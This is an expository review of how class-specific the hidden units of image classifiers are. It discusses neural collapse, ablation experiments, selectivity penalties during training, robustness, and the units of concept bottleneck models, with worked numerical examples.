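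Longer training may act through neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. By Chou and colleagues' definition, differences between images of the same class disappear from the final hidden layer late in training. In a fully collapsed network, every red fox photograph would produce the same 2,048 activations. Each unit would have a single value for each class, making it perfectly class-consistent.

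That still leaves open whether a unit is on for one class or for five hundred. Complete collapse also puts the classes at equal distances from one another. If $\mu_c$ is the mean list of activations for class $c$, $\mu$ is the mean over all classes and there are $C$ classes, the centred means have equal lengths and

$$\cos(\mu_c - \mu,\ \mu_{c'} - \mu) = -\frac{1}{C-1} \quad \text{for } c \neq c'$$

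Rotating all the activation lists with a matrix $Q$ preserves the distances and angles between them. If the output weights undo the rotation, the predictions also stay the same, because $Wh = (WQ^T)(Qh)$. The individual units, however, can change completely.

Real units can't take every rotation, since they can't go below zero, but a small example shows that this doesn't settle the matter:

| Class | Four class detectors | Three shared units |
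|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Dog | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Frog | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Truck | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Both columns satisfy the conditions for collapse, and any two classes are $\sqrt{2}$ apart in each. Every unit in the left column has a selectivity index of 1. Every unit in the right column is on for two of the four classes and has an index of 0.5. The first of these shared units could be a fur unit, while the third mixes cats with trucks.

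The two arrangements differ in the angle between the lists before centring. On the left they are at right angles, so multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. If no activation is negative, the sum can be zero only if every product is zero, so no unit is on for both classes. Collapse with right angles would therefore produce only class-specific units. Training might favour this arrangement if it also kept activations small, because the squared activations add up to 4 on the left and 6 on the right. It is a guess that this happened with the V2 weights, but it would be fairly easy to check because the weights are public.

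The V1 and V2 comparison can't separate these causes because the recipe changed in several ways at once. Separating them would require a series of networks that differ in only one ingredient, with class-specific units counted the same way in each.

### Other architectures and vision transformers

Chou and colleagues examined in more detail how training affects the geometry of the last hidden layer. In one experiment they trained several convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, optimizers and amounts of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). All reached over 99% accuracy on the training images and 88% to 95% on the test images. They then froze the hidden layers and fitted a new linear layer to classify images from another dataset. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ drastically on the new classes, so test accuracy is a poor guide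 to what the hidden layer has learned.

One of the best predictors was the effective dimension, which estimates how many directions a class's images spread in, counting only those that help tell classes apart. Networks that compressed each class into fewer directions tended to do worse on new classes.

Chou and colleagues then compared the V1 and V2 weights of 20 architectures. V2 is always more accurate on ImageNet, but it has the lower effective dimension in 13 of the 14 pairs in their results table. In RegNet_Y 1.6GF, a convolutional network, for example, effective dimension falls from 11.1 to 8.6, ImageNet accuracy rises from 78% to 81%, and accuracy on aircraft types falls from 43% to 26%. This would be expected if V2 units were more closely tied to the ImageNet classes, since a red fox detector doesn't help classify aircraft. But the geometric measures, like neural collapse, don't change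 when the activations rotate, so they can show that classes have become more compressed but not that single units have become class-specific.

V2 doesn't always mean more compression, either. In WideResNet-50-2, a close relative of ResNet-50, the dimension rises from 9.2 to 10.6 with V2, and V2 does better on eight of nine other datasets.

The list includes three vision transformers, which split an image into patches and exchange information between them instead of sliding filters across the image. V2 has the lower dimension in all three, with the largest drop in ViT-L/16, from 9.6 to 6.5. The lower dimension didn't reliably hurt performance on new classes. V1 did better on seven of the nine datasets for the smallest transformer, but on four for ViT-L/16 and one for the largest, ViT-H/14. The recipes varied between models, so these pairs may not differ in the same ways as the two ResNet-50s.

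There is much less evidence about single units in vision transformers. Wehrheim and colleagues' image-generating method doesn't yet work for transformers, because transformer units represent particular regions of the picture and the generator can't alter regions separately. Chou and colleagues included transformers in their measurements, but they measured whole layers, not single units. Applying the 3% or 44% figure from ResNet-50 to a transformer would therefore be premature.

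## Whether networks need class-selective units

The two sets of ResNet-50 weights suggest that a network can classify photographs with many class detectors or with few. Since 2018, researchers have argued about whether class-selective units are important to a network's performance or only a by-product of training. Nearly all of them use the class selectivity index, so they call a unit "class-selective" if its index is high, even if several classes activate it.

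### Silencing units in a trained network

The usual test is ablation, which means holding a unit's activation at a constant, usually zero, and measuring how much worse the network does on the test images. Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time in three networks: a small fully connected one that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting rise in test loss, the error score that training is meant to lower.

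Silencing the most class-selective units did not do the most damage, which suggests that the networks did not rely mainly on them. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, which is close to none. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so silencing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In the ResNet-50, too, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying these units to understand the network might be misleading.

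They also silenced growing groups of units, but in random order, so these tests don't measure the effect of selectivity. Networks that had memorised partly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst. Networks that generalise well apparently depend less on any small set of units, whatever those units respond to.

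Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that silencing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. For example, in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, silencing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Silencing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

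Overall accuracy can hide the loss of a class-selective unit. Every class has the same number of test images, so the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops for the 365 classes. Even if silencing a unit took one class from 100% to 0%, overall accuracy would fall by only 100/365 ≈ 0.27 points, or 0.1 on ImageNet, and a perfect class detector would look almost as dispensable as a useless unit. With ten classes, the same loss would lower overall accuracy by 10 points. Averaging may therefore explain the ImageNet result of Morcos and colleagues, but it is a poor explanation for their results on digits and CIFAR-10.

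More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet each lower accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when silenced. Some of a unit's largest drop is expected by chance, because it is picked from 365 classes. But when Zhou and colleagues silenced random directions in the same layer, each a mixture of all its units, the largest drops were smaller. Picking the worst class therefore doesn't fully explain the damage from single units.

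Both teams found that silencing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less. But Zhou and colleagues also found that silencing these units did more damage to the worst-affected class. This damage also tended to be greater for units that more closely matched a visual concept people had marked in images, but the relationship was weaker. Zhou and colleagues took that as a sign that such units contribute to many classes. The bed unit fits that reading because it responds to one concept and matters a great deal for youth hostels without being specific to them.

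In another test, Zhou and colleagues found the units whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. Silencing five of them lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and silencing ten lowered it by more than 40, while silencing random units made almost no difference. This shows that a class can depend on a few units, but not that those units are class-selective, because the researchers chose them by their effect on accuracy.

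Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, silenced groups of units in fully connected networks in order of selectivity, which they measured using information theory. When they ranked the units of all layers together, selectivity was a poor guide to importance, as Morcos and colleagues had found. But more selective units were more important when they ranked each layer separately, at least in networks that set negative activations to zero.

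Both results can hold because of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose an early layer has two units with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and silencing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. A late layer has two units with selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and silencing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer the more selective unit matters more, but across the network the two most selective units matter least. The example resembles real networks, in which Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rises with depth and that silencing early units does more damage.

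The paradox doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Morcos and colleagues also found no positive relationship when they looked at each layer of their convolutional networks separately. The results may differ because the types of network differed, or because Morcos and colleagues silenced single units while Amjad and colleagues silenced groups.

### Why ablation can't show what a network needed to learn

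Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, identify two problems with all such experiments, one of which is redundancy. Suppose two identical deer detectors each add 4 points to the score for "deer", and the runner-up class has 3 points. With one detector silenced, "deer" still wins by 4 to 3, but with both silenced it loses by 0 to 3. Tested one at a time, both detectors look unimportant, although the network can't recognise deer without them. Amjad and colleagues describe another team's experiments in which silencing two units often did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if units back each other up.

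The other problem is that the rest of the network was trained with the unit in place. When silencing the bed unit makes a network worse at recognising youth hostels, this shows that the network uses the unit, but not that it had to develop one. If training had somehow prevented any single unit from responding to beds, the network might have spread the same information over ten units and recognised youth hostels just as well.

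Ablation can therefore greatly understate or overstate a property's importance. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) tried to measure the redundancy directly. For each unit, they generated an image that activated it strongly, then counted how many other units in the layer had a higher activation for that image. In the early layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, selective units had more of these possible substitutes than other units did. The pattern weakened in deeper layers, and a VGG16 trained on ImageNet didn't show it. Because the count compares raw activations, a unit whose activations are always low will seem easy to replace even if no other unit responds to the same thing.

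### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation by changing the training itself. They added the selectivity index to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_{u,l}$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for a classifier, in which $y_c$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. The second term contains the mean selectivity, $\mu_{SI}$, which averages the index $SI$ over the $U_l$ units of each layer and then over the $L$ layers, so that late layers, which have more units, don't dominate. Since training lowers the loss, a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity, a positive $\alpha$ encourages it, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary training. The output layer is exempt because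 it has to be class-selective.

They trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and a ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They repeated training 20 times for each setting.

| Network | Mean index with ordinary training | Accuracy when training discourages selectivity | Accuracy when training encourages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | Rises from 51.6% to 53.6% at an index of 0.22; same as ordinary training at 0.12 | Falls to about 25% at $\alpha$ = 5 |
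| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | Unchanged at an index 2.5 times lower; about 2 points lower at an index 20 times lower | 5 points lower at $\alpha$ = 0.7 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.5 points lower at an index 5 times lower; about 1 point lower at an index 10 times lower | Significantly lower even at $\alpha$ = 0.1 |

These networks can clearly do without most of the selectivity they normally learn, but that selectivity is modest. In a dataset with 200 classes, an ideal on/off unit with an index of 0.35 is on for about 97 classes, and one with an index of 0.22 is on for about 128. The ResNet18 that gained 2 points mostly lost a mild preference for some classes over others, rather than many class detectors.

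A network could also lower a unit's index without making the unit worse at separating the classes, for example by adding a constant to every activation. Leavitt and Morcos checked their results with precision, the share of a unit's top images that belong to one class. Adding a constant doesn't change which images are at the top, but precision fell too, so an added constant can't fully explain the lower index.

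A network could also move the selectivity from single units into combinations of units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity. The highest value they found fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. This exception isn't surprising, because the output layer is linear, so an accurate classifier must have class-selective directions just before it, though they don't have to line up with single units.

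The penalty's effect also depended on depth. When Leavitt and Morcos applied it only to the first three layers, the ResNet18 improved and the ResNet20 changed little. When they applied it only to the last three, the ResNet18 gained less than half a point at best, and the ResNet20 got worse. The evidence that selectivity is unnecessary is therefore weakest near the output, where class-selective units are most common.

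The reason encouraging selectivity hurts accuracy is less clear. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out the explanation that units had stopped responding to any image, because switching to a type of unit that can't go silent in this way didn't restore accuracy. A shortage of units may be part of the reason. The early layers of a ResNet18 have 64 channels each, so if every channel responded to a single class, at least 136 of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet would have no unit in a given early layer. But accuracy also dropped when Leavitt and Morcos encouraged selectivity only in the last three layers, which have 512 channels each, enough for two per class.

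The title *Selectivity Considered Harmful* is too broad for these results. With its V2 weights, ResNet-50 seems to have many class detectors in its last hidden layer, yet it is more accurate on ImageNet than with its V1 weights. Rewarding selectivity directly did harm in these experiments, but a training recipe that produces selective units for other reasons does not necessarily do harm.

### Selectivity early in training

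If networks can do without much of their selectivity, it is odd that they learn it. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the reason by tracking ResNet-50s over 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It fell again within a few epochs in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers, at an index of about 0.7. Units with that index are still far from being class detectors, because an ideal unit with an index of 0.7 is on for about 177 of the 1,000 classes.

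Ranadive and colleagues then silenced units at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers, this did more damage in the first epochs than later, although the effect was less clear in one of the three groups of layers. Silencing units in random order did even more damage in these layers at every stage of training. The selective units mattered more than random ones only in the last group of layers, where this held throughout training. This fits the layer-by-layer results of Leavitt and Morcos.

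Ranadive and colleagues also used the same penalty, with $\alpha$ = −20, on the early and middle layers. The network learned much less well if the penalty was active from the start, but did almost as well as an ordinary one if it began after five epochs, or even after one. They suggest that a new network behaves almost like a single linear layer, so that all layers learn crude class-selective features together and later layers build on the features of earlier ones. The selectivity that remains in the early layers of a trained network would then be left over from this stage. In support of this, they found that early and late layers represent images similarly during the first epochs but not afterwards.

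The experiment is good evidence that timing matters, but Ranadive and colleagues call the early rise in selectivity "essential", which may be too strong. The penalty was very large. At a mean index of 0.35 it adds 7 to the loss, about as much as the cross-entropy of a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes (ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9). With a weaker penalty ($\alpha$ = −1), it hardly mattered when the penalty began. When they switched off the strong penalty after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20. This shows that suppressing selectivity in the first few epochs causes no permanent damage, but not that selective features are unnecessary, since the network may have learned them later. Extra selectivity in the first epochs made the networks less accurate.

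### Damaged and adversarial images

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested how well networks trained with their selectivity penalty classify images with common defects such as noise and blur. Discouraging selectivity raised a ResNet18's mean accuracy on damaged Tiny ImageNet pictures from 13.5% to 17%. It helped with all 15 types of damage in the ResNet18 and with 14 of them in a ResNet50. The results were similar after they controlled for accuracy on clean images.

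Selectivity and robustness seem to influence each other. Training a network with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each image to make a classifier more robust, lowered its selectivity about as much as a weak penalty on selectivity did.

Networks with less selectivity were easier to fool with adversarial images, the reverse of the result for random damage. An adversarial image contains small changes that an attacker has computed from the network's own weights to make it choose a wrong class. In a workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos report that the output of less selective networks changes more in response to a small change in the input. Random damage rarely pushes an image in the most harmful direction, but an attacker looks for that direction, so a more sensitive network could do better on randomly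 damaged images and worse on adversarial ones.

There may therefore be no single best amount of selectivity, even for one network. All of these experiments used convolutional networks designed in 2016 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about how a vision transformer would respond to the penalty. A classifier that gets 17% of damaged images right is also of little practical use.

### What redundancy leaves undecided

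Two more recent papers test related questions, but neither applies the selectivity penalty to a current image classifier. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) comes closest to paralleling the results of Zhou and colleagues, but in a model for sound. Silencing 26 units identified as class-specific for both classical music and jazz affected the classification of musical genres, while silencing random units had no effect. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) discusses both sides of the 2018 dispute, but its experiments rank single weights by size and measure how much accuracy depends on them.

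Two studies of language models show how strong redundancy can be. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected units that help distinguish human-written from machine-written text, and replaced their activations with the average. For text by GPT-4, this lowered the accuracy of a detector that used all 9,216 units by 0.03 points, from 98.8%. The loss was similarly negligible for four of the other five text generators and about 1 point for the fifth. The paper attributes this to thousands of other units that carry much the same information.

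*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that silencing a unit that separates grammatical words such as "the" from content words hardly changed the model's predictions. The paper argues for removing a feature's whole direction instead, which takes the feature out of every unit that carries it. That is a better test of whether the network uses the feature, but it can't show whether any one unit matters, because it alters all of those units together.

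A different approach is to silence many combinations of units. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025), a mask $m$ lists which units stay on, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each mask when the network performs task $t$ correctly:

$$P(m \mid t, \text{correct}) \propto P(\text{correct} \mid t, m)\,P(m)$$

The two identical deer detectors can be switched on or off in four ways, and the network recognises deer in three of them. If all masks are equally likely beforehand, each detector is on in two thirds of the successful masks. A unit that deer recognition requires would be on in all of them, and an irrelevant unit in half. These fractions distinguish duplicates from both other kinds of unit, whereas silencing one unit at a time can't tell a duplicate from an irrelevant unit. However, every additional unit doubles the number of masks,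 so one can only try a tiny sample for a layer with 2,048 units.

Regularisation can also change how much a network relies on shared units. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses a game-theoretic method to divide the credit for each digit among the units of small digit classifiers. The credit was spread fairly evenly in networks trained without a penalty on the weights, but with a penalty that favours small or zero weights, a few units became hubs that contributed a great deal to several digits. The most important units in the penalised networks were shared between classes, so a unit can be important without being class-specific, even when the measure of importance takes other units into account.

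A trained network can depend heavily on a few units for a particular class, as Zhou and colleagues found, even if a network trained differently could manage without such units, as Leavitt and Morcos found. Someone explaining an existing classifier mainly needs evidence about which units that network depends on, while someone designing a classifier needs evidence about whether a network can be trained to work without them.

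Neither kind shows how many concepts the units respond to. When Leavitt and Morcos lowered selectivity, each unit could have come to respond to one concept shared across classes, like the fur unit, or to a mixture of unrelated things, and the selectivity index would be the same either way. Zhou and colleagues provide a little evidence from an AlexNet they trained with dropout in its last convolutional layer, which switched off a random half of the channels at each training step. Class information then spread more evenly over the layer, and silencing any one unit did less damage to the class it affected most. But far fewer units matched a visual concept that people had marked in images, so in that network, at least, the units became both less class-specific and harder to interpret.

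## How class-specific the units of concept bottleneck models are

Each unit in a supervised concept bottleneck model learns to reproduce one column of the concept labels. The number of classes it responds to therefore depends mostly on those labels and can largely be predicted from them before training, whereas in an ordinary classifier that number is a product of training.

### What the bird labels fix in advance

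In the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used, each photograph had a single annotator without expertise in birds. Some annotators might mark a belly as red and others as "rufous", a reddish brown. The majority vote removes such differences, so all photographs of a class have the same labels. Koh and colleagues call this an approximation that is mostly true of these birds. It fails where males and females or young and adult birds look different, and where the photograph doesn't show the labeled part.

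The labels are also shared because of the ten-species minimum, which reduced 312 attributes to 112. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Koh and colleagues set this minimum because rarer attributes have too few positive examples to learn from. A species has about 30 training photographs, so an attribute found in only two species would have about 60 positive examples. The minimum removed every attribute that could have produced a narrowly class-specific unit, so the sharing partly reflects which concepts they selected.

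For the attributes that remained, Koh and colleagues report about one positive label to nine negative ones on average, so a typical attribute belongs to about 20 of the 200 species. A unit that copied such an attribute perfectly would have a class selectivity index of 180/218 ≈ 0.83, which looks highly class-specific, but its entropy would be ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which corresponds to 20 classes. Its best species would supply 5% of its total activation, or 10% if the attribute belonged to only ten species. In the ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same birds, the best species supplied 2% on average. By this measure, units that matched their labels would be somewhat narrower than ordinary ones but still far from being class detectors. The comparison slightly overstates how much narrower the concept units are, because faint responses to many species lower the figure for an ordinary unit, while a perfect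 copy of the labels has no faint responses.

A concept bottleneck model can use concept labels that vary within a class. Koh and colleagues also built a model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Radiologists had assessed each x-ray separately, so two knees with the same grade could have different concept labels. But class-level labels are common in this field. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses both the birds and a set of 37,322 animal images in 50 classes. In both datasets, all images of a class have the same concept labels.

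Sharing concepts between classes may make a model more robust. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path. They reshuffled the backgrounds for the test images. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. They explain that an attribute shared by several species appears against several backgrounds during training, so the background is a poorer clue to the attribute than to the species. This is plausible, but they didn't test a bottleneck with class-specific concepts, so we can't separate the effect of sharing from other effects of concept training.

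### Binary units without concept labels

Park and colleagues' Implicit Concept Bottleneck Model does not use concept labels. They require its concepts to be class-consistent, binary, and complete. Completeness means that a classifier using only these concepts should lose little accuracy.

To get binary units, they change the activation function of the last hidden layer, the formula that turns a unit's input $x$ into its activation. The obvious choice would be a step from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$. But neural networks learn by following slopes, and a step is flat everywhere except at the jump. Park and colleagues therefore train with a smooth substitute:

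$$\mathrm{HTAF}(x) = \sigma\big(\alpha_1 \tanh(\alpha_0 x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

With $\alpha_0 = 2$ and $\alpha_1 = 11$, one of the settings Park and colleagues tried, an input of 0.1 gives an activation of 0.9, and an input of −0.1 gives 0.1. The more familiar function $\sigma(22x)$ is equally steep at zero but flattens much faster. At $x = 2$ its slope is about $2 \times 10^{-18}$, compared with $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the new function. A unit with an activation close to 1 can therefore still change during training, though slowly. After training, they replace the smooth function with an exact step.

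A WideResNet, a convolutional network with many channels per layer, was trained on CIFAR-10 and classified 96.1% of the test images correctly with binary units, against 95.7% for the ordinary version. On the bird photographs, the binary version reached 77.3%, against 72.5% for a supervised concept bottleneck model. The units seem to be complete, but this doesn't show that they represent attributes, because units that merely encoded the class would also be complete.

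Park and colleagues' evidence for class specificity is the histogram of deer images, in which the units of their model gathered at the two ends and those of the ordinary network did not. They also made histograms for the other nine classes and drew the same conclusion.

If these also divide about evenly, so that the average unit is on for five of the ten classes, an ideal unit of this kind has a selectivity index of 5/13 ≈ 0.38. Leavitt and Morcos found a similar mean, 0.35, in an ordinary VGG16 on the same dataset. So the units that Park and colleagues call class-specific would score about the same as ordinary units on the best-known measure of class selectivity.

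Units could differ widely and still average five classes each. If half of the units were always on and the other half always off, all ten histograms would have the same two peaks. Such a network couldn't classify anything, so some units must distinguish between classes, but finding out how many do would require counting the classes that activate each unit. If most units split the classes in half, the layer resembles an efficient code, since four such units are enough to give each of ten classes its own pattern.

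### Whether the ordinary network had a fair test

Park and colleagues set each ordinary unit's threshold so that it was on as often as its counterpart in their model, which puts narrow units at a disadvantage. Suppose an ordinary unit detects trucks, activating strongly for them and faintly for everything else. If its counterpart is on for half of all images, its threshold must be low enough that it is too. Trucks make up only a tenth of the images, so the other 40% must come from the remaining nine classes, where small differences between faint activations decide which images pass. The unit would then be on for about 4 in 9 deer images, for example, which is in the middle of the histogram. It would count as inconsistent for nine of the ten classes, even though it responds strongly to only one.

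Thresholding also discards information that an ordinary network uses. When Park and colleagues set each ordinary unit to 0 if it was below its median and 1 if it was above, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.6% to 90.0%. A unit whose activation for every deer lies between 4.9 and 5.1 responds to deer consistently, but a threshold of 5 would set it to 0 for some deer and 1 for others.

A further test in the same paper gives a better idea of the size of the difference. Park and colleagues trained a simple model to predict from an image's class alone whether each unit was on. The best prediction for a class is whichever state is more common in it, so with equally sized classes the accuracy for a unit is

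$$\frac{1}{C} \sum_{c} \max(q_c,\ 1 - q_c)$$

where $q_c$ is again the share of images of class $c$ that switch the unit on. Park and colleagues call the average over all units "concept accuracy", although no named concept enters into it.

| Last hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | Image accuracy | Unit states predicted from the class |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with HTAF | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Trained with $\sigma(50x)$ | 95.7% | 91.6% |
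| Trained with a step and a substitute slope | 94.3% | 89.7% |
| Ordinary, thresholded at the median | 90.0% | 88.4% |

A median threshold switches each unit on for about half of all images, so guessing a unit's state without knowing the class would be right only about 50% of the time. On average, an ordinary unit is in its usual state for 88.4% of the images of a class, compared with about 96% for a unit trained with HTAF. Ordinary units were therefore already fairly class-consistent, which is easy to miss in the histograms. The gap is wider on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, at 84.6% with HTAF and 70.8% for ordinary units.

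The two middle rows are probably the fairer comparison because those networks were also trained for binary units. They score only one to three points above the thresholded network, so the demand for binary outputs doesn't by itself explain HTAF's advantage. The scores may still be biased, because a unit that is nearly always on or off scores high whatever the classes are. Knowing how often the units in each network activate would make the comparison more reliable.

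### How the binary units get their names

The language model GPT-5 named the units. One of its two lists of class names comes from images that push a unit close to 1, and the other from images that leave it close to 0, so a class with images in both groups can appear in both lists.

The five units with the largest output weights for Bewick's wren, a small brown bird, are named for woodland birds, bill shape, open or dense habitat, feeding method, and the absence of yellow plumage. Each name divides the 200 species into two broad groups. The five weights range only from 0.084 to 0.107, so no unit comes close to determining the species alone.

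Some of the names fit only loosely. The "on" group of the bill unit includes birds with wide gapes for catching insects in flight, hooked bills for tearing prey, and spear-like bills for diving after fish. These bills are all used to catch moving prey, but they look quite different in a photograph. The "off" group of the habitat unit consists of birds from thickets and birds from wetlands. Park and colleagues say the food unit is off for the wren because the bird prefers dense, brushy habitats, but that explanation would suit the habitat unit better. A stricter test would leave some species out of the lists and check whether the name predicts how the unit responds to them.

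### Concept lists for one class or for many

A language model can write the concepts for a dataset that has no concept annotations. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models with one pool of concepts for all classes from models with a separate list for each class. With separate lists, dogs and horses can each have their own unit named "a tail".

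The number of concepts gives a rough idea of how much sharing there is. If each of $C$ classes has $s$ concepts on average and the model has $m$ different concepts in total, the average concept belongs to $Cs/m$ classes. Zhao and colleagues rate models by an efficiency score that lowers the accuracy of models with many concepts:

$$\mathrm{CEA} = \frac{\mathrm{ACC}}{(\log_k m)^{0.25}}, \qquad k = \lceil \log_2 C \rceil$$

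Here $k$ is the number of on/off units that would be enough to give each class its own pattern. Solving the formula for $m$ gives the number of concepts from the published scores. On ImageNet, where $k$ is 10, the model by Zhao and colleagues has an accuracy of 74.0% and a score of 54.6%. The fourth power of 74.0/54.6 is 3.37, so the model has about $10^{3.37}$ ≈ 2,400 concepts. The same calculation gives roughly 50,000 for LaBo, which has a separate list of about 50 concepts for each of the 1,000 classes. It gives about 4,600 for the label-free model that draws on GPT-3, in which all classes share one pool. If each class used ten concepts in the model by Zhao and colleagues, the average concept would belong to about four classes.

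A unit from one class's list can also respond to other classes. If its activation measures how well a picture matches the phrase "four legs", it will respond to dogs even if the phrase came from the list for horses. The lists make the units' activations class-specific only if the training labels follow the lists, as in the model by Zhao and colleagues.

To build that model, they show GPT-4o a few varied pictures of each class and ask for concepts. They then use CLIP, a model that represents images and text as lists of numbers in a common space, to measure how well every picture matches every phrase. They discard phrases that don't match their own class's pictures well enough. They merge remaining phrases whose matches follow nearly the same pattern across all the pictures, and the merged concept belongs to every class that had either phrase. Finally, they limit how many concepts may belong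 to only one class. This limit ranged from zero to eight per class in their experiments, so how class-specific the concepts are depends partly on this setting.

Two phrases must have a similarity of at least 0.9996 to merge, which is less strict than it sounds because the similarity is a cosine between two lists of matches that are all positive. Such cosines are always high if the matches vary little. For example, if the matches for each phrase averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, two phrases whose matches vary independently would already have a cosine of 0.99, and 0.9996 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.96. Phrases for different things that nearly always occur together, such as hooves and a mane, could conceivably be merged into a unit that is named after one concept but represents both.

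The training labels are where the lists take effect. If $A_{ij}$ is the match between image $i$ and concept $j$, $y_i$ is the class of the image and $C_j$ is the set of classes that concept $j$ belongs to, the label is

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i \in C_j \text{ and } A_{ij} > 0.20 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose GPT-4o lists "four legs" for dogs and horses but not for deer. Every photograph of a deer then gets the label 0, even when its legs are clearly visible, and the unit learns something like "four legs, but not on a deer". This makes the unit more class-specific and its name less accurate. The labels are less consistent within a class than the bird labels, since a photograph of a horse with its legs hidden can get a 0.

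The partly shared model was more accurate than LaBo on ImageNet (74.0% against 72.1%) and on the birds (70.1% against 66.8%), so using a smaller, partly shared set of concepts doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But the models also differ in how they obtain their concepts, so the gain may not come from sharing.

Many of these models also have a sparse output layer, which links each class to only a few concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) lists the links of such a model for CIFAR-10, with a budget of about ten per class. "Antler" counts in favour of deer alone, but "ruminant" counts in favour of deer and birds, and "galley" in favour of ships and cats. The paper describes 13 of the positive links as clearly irrelevant, compared with 5 for its own method. A concept unit can apparently count in favour of a class unrelated to its name, perhaps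 because the unit responds to something other than what its name describes.

Sparse links also don't imply that the model as a whole uses few concepts. Ten links for each of 1,000 classes make 10,000 links, enough to connect each of 2,400 concepts to about four classes. An explanation of one prediction can be short even if the model uses nearly every concept for at least one class.

Models that discover their own concepts can also end up with units shared between classes. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), a model learned concepts from handwritten digits, and each concept covered the same pattern in digits of different classes. One concept covered the vertical stroke of a 9, and setting it to zero made the network's reconstruction of the 9 look like a 0. This is a convincing example of a unit that represents a part rather than a whole class. But the evidence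 that each concept is consistent comes mainly from the five images that activated it most, a test that can easily miss weaker responses to unrelated things.

### Concept leakage

A concept unit may carry information about the class beyond what its concept provides, which researchers call leakage. Suppose crows and ravens both have the label "black wings", and the unit's score is usually 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens. Both scores count as "yes", but the output layer can separate the two birds with a threshold of 0.9. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that leakage can also occur when concepts are strictly on or off. For example, a network might switch on "hooked bill" for ravens that don't have one because this helps to identify them.

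Class-level labels encourage leakage. A network that recognised the species could infer all 112 concept labels correctly without detecting any of the attributes in the photograph. The jointly trained model of Koh and colleagues matched about 97% of the labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the class-level labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agree for only about 82% of image-concept pairs. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator had marked an attribute as present but the majority vote had removed it.

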